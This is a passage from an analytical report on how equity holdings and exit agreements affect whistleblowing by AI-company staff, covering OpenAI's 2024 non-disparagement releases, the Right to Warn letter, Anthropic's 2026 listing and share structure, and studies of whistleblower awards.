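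The trial didn't resolve any of this. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, but the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. Many witnesses also had reasons to present events in a particular way. When he testified, Sutskever still held his stake and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

Unlike most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, Sutskever didn't have to go outside the organisation to be heard. The directors believed him and removed the chief executive, but Sutskever still lost because his colleagues got the decision reversed. An OpenAI employee who watched those five days would have had good reason to lower their estimate of p, the chance that a report is upheld, for any future complaint about Altman, whether or not they owned any units. Equity held by colleagues can therefore discourage someone with no stake from disclosing, if those colleagues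 have enough to lose and can threaten to leave together.

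## OpenAI's exit agreements: vested equity made conditional on silence

When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023, most of them probably assumed they would keep their vested equity. Six months later, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for life. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

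### How the agreement worked

OpenAI's staff held their profit units through holding companies named Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of each grant vested on its first anniversary and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years.

Employees who left lost their unvested units, which is normal. But the company would also cancel their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A release is a promise not to sue over past events, and companies often ask for one in exchange for severance pay. The Aestas agreement required only a release of claims, but it let the company approve the wording.

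The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing employees went much further. It barred them from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" meant to harm the company's reputation, with no end date and no exception for true criticism. They also had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except close family and professional advisers. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. In return, employees kept units that had already vested.

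Departing employees had seven days to sign the release before it lapsed. Vox obtained emails in which OpenAI representatives resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer and warned one employee that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in to the pressure and signed.

When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. It stopped claiming that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This was nearly as bad as losing the units, but OpenAI could still say truthfully that it had never taken them away. Holders needed the company's consent to transfer units, and the manager of Aestas, another OpenAI company, decided who could sell in a tender offer, how much and at what price. Holders couldn't count on income from the units either, because the company might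 never make a profit, according to the first page of the Aestas agreement.

The Aestas agreement gave the company two other powers it could have used against a critic. It could buy out a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value, ending that person's share in any later growth. It could also cancel the vested units of someone it had removed for cause, or because it judged in good faith that their continued membership would seriously harm its interests. This second power is narrower than Vox's description, which has it covering any employee the company dismissed, but a company facing a damaging disclosure could plausibly invoke it.

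### Why this binds more tightly than unvested equity

Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, so those shares can no longer deter them. This is one reason former employees may find it easier to speak out, as Cheung and Rosendorff did after resigning from Theranos. OpenAI's agreement extended the financial threat to former employees by making their vested equity conditional on silence, and it had no expiry date.

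The earlier example of an employee with $4 million in vested shares shows how much difference this makes. Those shares keep a tenth of their value if the scheme collapses unaided, and half if the employee discloses early. If the company can cancel them after a disclosure, the employee keeps nothing, so D is zero. The stake cost of speaking, C, is then as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Chance of unaided collapse (q) | C if the employee keeps the shares | C if the company cancels them |
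|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 3.28 |
| 0.8 | −0.88 | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | −1.42 | 0.58 |

At q = 0.8, the threat of cancellation turns a gain of $880,000 from speaking into a loss of $1.12 million. Like the unvested shares in that example, cancellable shares never give their holder a financial reason to speak, however likely the collapse is.

The difference is even larger for wrongdoing that investors don't care about, such as a neglected safety test. An employee who revealed it would lose nothing on ordinary vested shares, but could lose the full $4 million under the exit agreement.

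Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. The secrecy also made silence more attractive to people who were still deciding, because they had less reason to expect former colleagues to talk.

The release allowed reports to government agencies, although employees had to give up money they might have recovered from OpenAI as a result of those reports. It mainly restricted what people could tell the press and the public. That restriction is serious when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, because there may be no agency with the authority to act on a report.

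OpenAI might not have been able to enforce the agreement. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A former employee who signed the release reports in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But a threat can deter people even if it might not be enforceable. Someone with $2 million in units who sees a 30% chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $600,000, and may also have to pay for a legal fight to settle whether OpenAI can take them.

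The threat wasn't the reason for every signature. The same former employee, who has since sold all their OpenAI equity, was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that the company could claw it back or stop them from selling.

OpenAI may also have offered unvested equity in exchange for silence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher it dismissed in 2024, says he was about to reach his first vesting date, with nearly $1 million of equity at stake. He says OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. He had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security, and says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. If his account is right, OpenAI was at least offering him something he would otherwise have lost, while people with vested units got nothing new for signing.

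### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the release, and understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested units after 60 days.

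TIME put Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. He estimated on the online forum LessWrong that it would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 they had left. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was about $350,000.

Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. The confidentiality promises he had made when he joined still applied, so refusing to sign the exit agreement didn't free him to publish company secrets. He expected to give up most of his family's wealth for the right to express opinions, which is hard to explain as self-interest. He told OpenAI he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

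Others in the discussion debated whether he should have given up the money, since he could have donated it to good causes. One replied that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety. On this view, signing would have damaged his future work and standing. A professional community can therefore offset some of the financial pressure to sign by thinking less of people who do, though this only works if it knows who has signed.

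Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). But he had made his decision weeks earlier, when he expected to lose them.

### OpenAI's reply and the signed documents

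After Piper's first article came out on 17 May, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper this was a change from the policy as they understood it. The next day, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

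Vox then published the documents. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023, and all three signatures on its signature page were his. Kwon and the head of human resources had signed a separation letter telling an employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" any vested units. The release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

Altman could have signed a long legal agreement without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that his denial was false. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the condition is in plain language in a short letter he signed. The emails to departing employees show that some people at OpenAI knew about the threat and used it. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge.

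OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's vested equity may well be true, but it doesn't show how effective the threat was, because the company would have little reason to cancel any units if nearly everyone signed.

By 23 May, OpenAI had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and was releasing most former employees from theirs. The exceptions were mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Vox noted that OpenAI still hadn't promised to let critics and people who refused to sign take part in tender offers.

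### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and governments didn't yet regulate many of the risks from AI. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a culture that allowed open criticism. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

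Seven of the 13 signed by name:

| Signatories | By name | Anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current or former Google DeepMind staff | 2 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous, even though the company had dropped its threat against vested equity less than two weeks before. They could still lose their jobs, their unvested equity and their colleagues' goodwill. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. With so few people, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that removing the exit agreement helped former employees more than current ones.

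Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they thought it justified. He argued that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive discussions. If he was right, stronger disclosure rights could mean that the people most willing to speak out have less to reveal. Similarly, in Friebel and Guriev's model, a chief executive can buy silence more cheaply when fewer people hold evidence.

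### The complaint to the SEC and the published policies

In July 2024, it emerged that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

The 2024 release supports these allegations only in part. One paragraph required the chief operating officer's written consent for any disclosure of confidential business information, but another allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency. The release also waived employees' right to money recovered from OpenAI, but SEC awards come from a government fund. An employee with seven days to decide and no lawyer could easily have misunderstood both points, so the wording may have discouraged reports that it permitted.

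In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which describes how staff can report problems and prohibits retaliation against those who do. Because the policy is public, outsiders can compare what the company promises with how it behaves. For people with large equity holdings, it matters whether the ban on retaliation covers losing a chance to sell shares as well as dismissal or demotion.

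Anthropic had also included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy published that month, it promised that any such clause wouldn't prevent people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. Without the second promise, outsiders couldn't know which former employees the company had paid not to criticize it.

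### Who may sell now

OpenAI changed its tender rules within weeks of the scandal. On 11 June, CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that current and former staff were worried about the company's power to decide who could take part in tender offers. By 24 June, OpenAI had agreed to let both groups participate equally in the annual offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

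Even with current and former staff treated equally, some people couldn't sell. When SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock that December, only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could take part (Fortune, 2024). Some staff were still unable to sell in the summer of 2026. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI that July after eight months with about $700,000 in vested shares. He couldn't sell them until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had ended. His shares had vested in under a year, so the one-year wait in the 2023 agreement can't have applied to them.

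Anthropic employees must stay six months before any stock vests, according to a former researcher interviewed for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so staff who hold its shares don't depend on tender offers to sell them and can't be punished for criticism by being excluded from one.

It isn't clear how much discretion OpenAI retains over individual sellers. The 2024 change was to a company policy, which is usually easier to reverse than a contract. OpenAI has also reorganised its for-profit business since then, so the Aestas agreement may no longer govern its employees' equity.

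### The size of the stake and the power to withdraw it

The threat to vested equity depended on how much someone held and whether the company could cancel it. An employee who left before any units vested had none to lose, however harsh the contract. If the company had no power to cancel vested units, even an employee with $10 million of them would have worried only about how a disclosure affected the units' value.

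In May 2024, OpenAI gave up much of its power to withdraw former employees' vested equity, while the size of their holdings stayed the same. Five former employees signed the Right to Warn letter by name soon afterwards, which suggests that this power had discouraged people from speaking. The evidence is weak because one of the five, Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign the exit agreement, and the publicity may have encouraged the others. We also can't tell how many former employees had wanted to speak before. Those who signed the agreement with nothing to disclose gave up little, and those who knew company secrets still had to keep them confidential after OpenAI released them from the non-disparagement clause.

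Ho's case also suggests that a large holding doesn't always keep a former employee quiet. His shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, but within a day of leaving he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that former colleagues should sell if they could. Under the old agreement, he might have worried that this counted as disparagement. But he was giving a financial opinion, not exposing wrongdoing, and the attention may have helped the company he had just started.

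For current staff, the size of the stake probably matters more than the exit agreement, because they would lose their unvested equity if they were fired, even if their vested shares were safe. The agreement can't explain much of their silence, except that it makes resigning and then speaking more expensive.

Rules about selling shares needn't discourage disclosure if they apply equally to everyone. Ho has to wait to sell whether he praises OpenAI or criticises it, so speaking costs him money only if it lowers the share price. But a company that can decide who sells can make critics wait while letting their former colleagues sell.

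## Large holdings in 2026: Anthropic's listing, a resignation and an open letter

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, which gave its staff a public price for their equity and a published timetable for selling it. Two earlier events that year offer some evidence of what people with such holdings will say in public, though neither exposed a secret. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

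### What Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* carries a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. On 30 September, holders of Anthropic's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested.

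Divided evenly among 5,300 people, $119 billion is about $22 million each. The comparable sums in Call and colleagues' sample were probably a few thousand dollars. The Anthropic average overstates what a typical employee has, because some of the options belong to former staff and senior staff hold far more than others. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received 14 million options in 2024. At the listing price of $83 a share, his gain on them would be over $1.1 billion before tax.

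These options behave almost like ordinary shares, because holders can buy at an average of just $2.91 each. A 20% fall in the share price from $83 would cut the average option's gain by 20.7%, from $80.09 to $63.49, so holders would lose from a collapse much as shareholders would. Armstrong, Taylor and colleagues linked misreporting to options that reward executives for volatility, but long-serving Anthropic staff have little incentive of that kind.

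The prospectus doesn't disclose what ordinary employees hold individually, and outside estimates of how many are rich differ. The estimates here come from Hill, operator of a marketplace for shares in private companies, and Sacra, a research firm. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives most of Hill's figures, and The Business Times gives Sacra's.

| Source | Threshold | People above it | What the estimate covers |
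|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | $1 million | About 5,100 | Employees' equity after the listing |
| Hill | $10 million | About 2,800 | The same |
| Hill | $100 million | About 600 | The same |
| Sacra | $1 million | About 2,800 | Vested equity before tax, including former employees' |

All of these numbers come from models built on public information, and Reuters could not verify them. Reports differ on whether Hill's 2,800 includes the 600 people above $100 million.

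Unvested equity may explain the gap between 5,100 and 2,800. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At least 3,300 of the 5,300 employees had therefore worked there for less than a year and could have vested only part of their grants. Hill's figure makes sense only if it includes a lot of unvested equity, which Sacra leaves out. If both models are roughly right, at least 2,300 of Hill's millionaires would leave with less than $1 million. Most of the money had vested, but a large share of the staff still had to stay to collect most of their own equity.

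### When staff can sell

Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results in early 2027. Financial Express's *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the rest of the timetable, which runs through 2027. The founders can sell up to 29% of their shares only after the first-quarter 2027 results or after 180 days, whichever is sooner, and the rest after the third-quarter results or a year.

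After the first two opportunities to sell, most employees will have to use an American 10b5-1 plan, in which they commit in writing to a number of shares, a price and a date, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They can commit only during a five-day window around the company's quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Other companies generally require such plans only for senior people.

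The plans are meant to help employees comply with insider-trading law. American law forbids employees to trade their company's shares on important information that the public doesn't have, or to pass it to others who trade on it. A plan protects employees only if they adopted it before learning the information. Suppose an engineer discovers in March that executives are hiding something that would lower the share price. The engineer can't lawfully sell in response, or set up a new plan to sell later, while the information remains secret. But sales under a plan adopted the previous November can go ahead.

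Scheduling sales in advance should make it easier for some employees to speak. Their holdings shrink whatever they learn, so they don't have to choose between selling and disclosing. Someone who discloses a secret in April can show that they arranged their March sale before they learned it, whereas Watkins had to admit that her Enron sales were improper. The schedule helps less in the first months, when most of the holding is still locked up.

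The plans could also affect how much staff know. Teresa Greenip, a financial adviser to Anthropic employees, said the arrangement could make it easier for executives to discuss information that might move the share price. If Friebel and Guriev are right, better-informed staff would be harder to keep quiet. But executives who wanted to hide a scheme could leave it out of these discussions.

Public trading also weakens the company's power over individual sellers. OpenAI could threaten to exclude a critic from its next tender offer, but once Anthropic's restrictions lapse, its shareholders can sell on the exchange. Outside scrutiny of a public company may also make secrets harder to keep. In the vesting experiments described earlier, longer vesting periods were associated with more reporting at public companies and less at private ones.

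### What a disclosure would cost a shareholder

*Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% in response to whistleblowers. An employee with $20 million in shares would lose $560,000 from a fall of that size, or $4 million if the price fell by 20%, the figure for fraud in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's work.

Selling reduces both losses. The table assumes that the whole holding has vested, that the employee sells as much as the first two opportunities allow, and that the price stays at $83 until the disclosure.

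| Stage | Shares still held | Loss at 2.8% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | $20 million | $0.56 million | $4.0 million |
| After selling 10% | $18 million | $0.50 million | $3.6 million |
| After selling another 35% | $11 million | $0.31 million | $2.2 million |

A loss of 2.8% is small compared with how much such a share ordinarily moves. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day, 17% above the listing price, so a $20 million holding gained about $3.4 million. Employees who have seen that may not give much weight to losing $560,000, which is 2.8% of the same holding.

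The average is a rough guide, because Bowen and colleagues studied allegations of financial misconduct. Investors might ignore a report about a neglected safety test, but evidence of a plot against a government could lead to prosecutions and destroy the company, in which case a shareholder would lose far more than 20%.

Being fired could also cost an employee more than either fall in the share price. About 39% of the gains on Anthropic's options were unvested in September. An employee with $20 million split the same way would forfeit the unvested $7.7 million if the company fired them for speaking. That is nearly 14 times the loss from a 2.8% fall, and a selling plan doesn't help because employees can't sell unvested shares.

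In one respect, large holdings can make it easier to speak out. An employee who had sold 45% of a vested $20 million stake would have $9 million before tax and could live without a salary, which few whistleblowers can do. If the remaining shares then lost a fifth of their value, the employee would lose $2.2 million, or 11% of the original stake. Kokotajlo risked about as much when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but that was most of his family's wealth.

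All of this applies only if staff want to sell, and the company's history may have discouraged them. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Another tender offer, in April 2026, paid $25.91 a share, less than a third of the listing price seven months later. Anyone who followed the usual advice to diversify missed most of the gain, and their colleagues will have noticed. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many employees used their right to sell on the first day.

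### What shareholders can vote on

Shares usually come with votes, so employees who own a large part of a company might be able to oppose its leaders without exposing anything. Anthropic's share structure largely prevents this. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Libnanews' *Anthropic* describe four classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff, founders | One vote a share, 49.9% in total on general matters |
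| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, among others | Generally none |

The 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, whose weight adjusts so that new Class A shares can't dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore can't control the company's general votes alone, but any four founders can. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, which is the main way staff votes could matter. If fewer than three founders remain eligible for 90 days in a row, the founders lose the share 450 days later.

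Staff can vote on general matters and on the minority of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. They can't outvote the founders on either, even if every outside investor sides with them. Options give no vote until the holder uses them to buy shares.

An employee who believed that the founders were abusing their power would therefore have to persuade someone else to act. The obvious candidate is the trust, which is supposed to have five independent trustees and can replace most of the board. Because the trust doesn't run the company day to day, it would probably need an insider to tell it about a well-hidden scheme. The staff could also threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees overruled their board this way in 2023, although they did so to reinstate the chief executive.

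### Interviews, pledges and donations

The Free Press Journal, relaying reporting by Axios, says Amodei has expressed concern that large financial incentives could make it harder to retain people committed to the company's mission. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said very few people had left and that staff understood what they would give up by leaving. Benson was guessing at other people's motives, and his business benefits from interest in such shares. But if he is right, some staff stayed for the money, as Amodei feared.

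One countermeasure is to hire people who care less about money. Candidates have reported being asked in interviews how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for tech workers, that they had honestly answered that they wouldn't be happy, and the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it. Two former employees dispute that interviewers ask this, according to Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, and another said that such questions are suggestions, not a fixed script.

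Even if interviewers ask the question, applicants can easily prepare for it. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer. The question also concerns a case where the leaders decide to sacrifice the share price for safety, which is very different from one where an employee must decide whether to expose those leaders. Someone who trusts the founders enough to accept a total loss on their shares may be slow to suspect them of wrongdoing.

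Belief in the mission can therefore reduce the influence of money on staff without making them more likely to expose a power grab. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a Washington Post article in which a former employee said that many staff think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power, because they believe they are building AI to benefit humanity. This is one person's impression of several thousand colleagues. If it is accurate, some employees might approve of steps towards a power grab that they would report if a rival took them.

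Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropy. Each has between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so each would keep about $4 billion. According to IBTimes UK, the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder who keeps the pledge would still want a high share price, because it would increase the donation.

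The same reasoning applies to staff, and Anthropic's matching scheme makes the effect larger. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. Suppose an early employee with $20 million in vested shares pledges half, and the company adds $30 million. If the price falls 20% while the charity still owns the shares, the charity loses $8 million and the employee loses $2 million. Without the pledge, the employee would have lost $4 million and the charity nothing.

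An employee who cared about the charity as much as about their own wealth would thus have more to lose by speaking out after the pledge than before it. They could also tell themselves that they were staying silent for a good cause. Once the charity has sold the shares, this effect disappears, and the employee's remaining stake is half what it was. Whether donations encourage or discourage disclosure therefore depends largely on how quickly the charity sells.

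### Stakes at the other companies

SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. The listing reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of the company's 22,000 employees, or 20%, compared with Hill's estimate of 96% at Anthropic. Many of the 4,400 had worked at SpaceX for more than a decade. The figure doesn't separate xAI's staff from people who build rockets, so it is weak evidence about the engineers most likely to learn of a scheme involving AI.

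OpenAI was still private in the summer of 2026. The known holdings there range from Ho's $700,000 to Sutskever's $7 billion. An employee who can't sell shares on an exchange has more reason to fear a disclosure that delays the next tender offer or the company's listing.

Staff at Google and Meta hold shares that have traded publicly for years. Large technology companies usually let employees sell freely except during blackout periods, so an employee who sells each batch of shares as it vests has only unvested equity at risk. Both companies also earn most of their money from advertising, so a disclosure about an AI project would probably affect their share prices less than Anthropic's. For an equally large holding, the financial deterrent to speaking out should therefore be weaker at Google or Meta, though a senior researcher with many unvested shares could still lose a great deal if dismissed.

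### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

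Coxon left too early for any of his Anthropic stock to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The amount he gave up isn't public. If he had waited two months, the first part of his grant would have vested shortly before the listing.

Unvested equity gives employees a reason to delay leaving, but Coxon left before his first vesting date. He may have thought the matter too urgent to wait, or he may have wanted people to believe him. A company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and an employee with shares could profit from the attention. Coxon insisted that the danger was "not a marketing stunt", which was easier to believe from someone without Anthropic shares. Holding shares should instead make an employee more credible when they reveal wrongdoing such as fraud, because they are acting against their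 own financial interest.

Coxon kept equity in OpenAI, though, and he criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic. He may have judged that a general warning wouldn't lower the value of his equity, and Anthropic's listing suggests that this would have been reasonable. Ten weeks after his post, Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first proposed, and investors asked for several times as many as were available. Some investors had earlier hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, but many things could have lowered that figure. Anyone at Anthropic who merely agreed with him in public and kept their job probably lost little of the value of their stake by speaking.

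Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is at least as informative as the resignation, because he criticised his employer's readiness while still working there, two months before the listing. It suggests that Anthropic's staff can express alarm about AI without expecting to lose their equity.

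Coxon didn't expose wrongdoing that Anthropic was hiding, although Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, according to Axios. They left after years of work, presumably with vested stock they could keep. Coxon gave up everything Anthropic had granted him, but he had been there so briefly that none of it had vested. Cheung and Shultz also left their employer before they had built up much of a stake. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023 could have far more to lose if speaking out damaged the company or led to dismissal.

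### Pacing the Frontier

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories in one version and later passed 1,200. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that work, but it didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

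The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. Altman said in an interview around the same time that the industry might have to pace itself.

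An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the chief executive and had no reason to fear dismissal. The letter also accommodated people who agreed on little else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools wouldn't become excessive.

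The request could still have cost the signatories money. If governments one day used such tools to slow AI development, the companies might grow more slowly and their shares might be worth less. Over a thousand people with equity accepted some risk of that, which is mild evidence that a stake doesn't make staff oppose everything that could lower its value. But the loss was distant and uncertain, and no single signature had much effect on it. A slowdown that applied to every company might even protect today's leaders by keeping rivals from overtaking them.

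The 2024 Right to Warn letter, with its request about confidential information, was much riskier to sign and drew only 13 signatures. Achiam, who had objected to it, signed the 2026 letter. Much had changed in two years, including the models' capabilities, so we can't tell from the difference in numbers how much employers' approval mattered. But staff do seem much more willing to sign a warning their employers endorse than a demand for the right to expose those employers.

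OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 also had hundreds of signatures and the support of the company's most powerful executive. Neither letter required employees to oppose the people who controlled their future pay. By contrast, an employee who revealed that executives had secretly promised a politician control over an AI system would be exposing something those executives wanted hidden, could be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and would lose every unvested share if dismissed.

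Coxon's warning falls between these cases, because Anthropic hadn't asked for it but it revealed no secrets. Sutskever's disclosure in 2023 is still the closest case of an employee with a very large stake revealing alleged misconduct against a chief executive's wishes, and he took his evidence to a board that was already prepared to listen.

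## Whistleblower awards compared with the equity they must offset

A large equity stake makes disclosure expensive, and governments can respond by paying whistleblowers. The United States already does this for some kinds of fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals that a company cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit) and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects because of a tip. Awards like these would help at AI companies only if insiders respond to money and the awards come reasonably close to the value of their shares.

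### Who exposes fraud when awards are available

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors, 7% for the SEC and 3% for shareholders.

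Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the money whistleblowers can receive under the False Claims Act. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so their insiders are more likely to have a claim. The researchers also considered two other explanations. One was that heavy regulation might make healthcare staff more alert to wrongdoing, but employees in regulated industries generally were not significantly more likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud. The other was that flatter organisations might let more people see what executives do. Employees did expose more frauds in industries with fewer layers of management, but the healthcare gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

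The comparison makes it likely that awards bring some people forward, but it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. They imply that only about one case in nine came from healthcare, and the study had just 27 employee whistleblowers, so the 41% probably represents about seven people. The 41% is also a share of exposed frauds only, so it would be higher if journalists and analysts paid less attention to hospitals, even if hospital staff were no more willing to report. False billing may also leave evidence in records that many clerks handle. The comparison doesn't include the value of each employee's shares, so it can't show how large an award has to be to outweigh a stake.

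Better evidence that awards cause disclosure comes from three American appeals court rulings that improved what whistleblowers could expect from a False Claims Act suit. Each ruling bound only the district courts under that appeals court, so *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) could compare bound courts with others, using more than 5,000 suits filed from 1994 to 2012. Courts bound by a ruling received 6.9% more suits. The increase is modest, but the rulings only improved existing awards.

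### What whistleblowers received and lost

Dyck and colleagues report that successful qui tam whistleblowers collected an average of $46.7 million, but that average comes from only three settled cases, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after years of waiting. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, less than 1/300 of that average.

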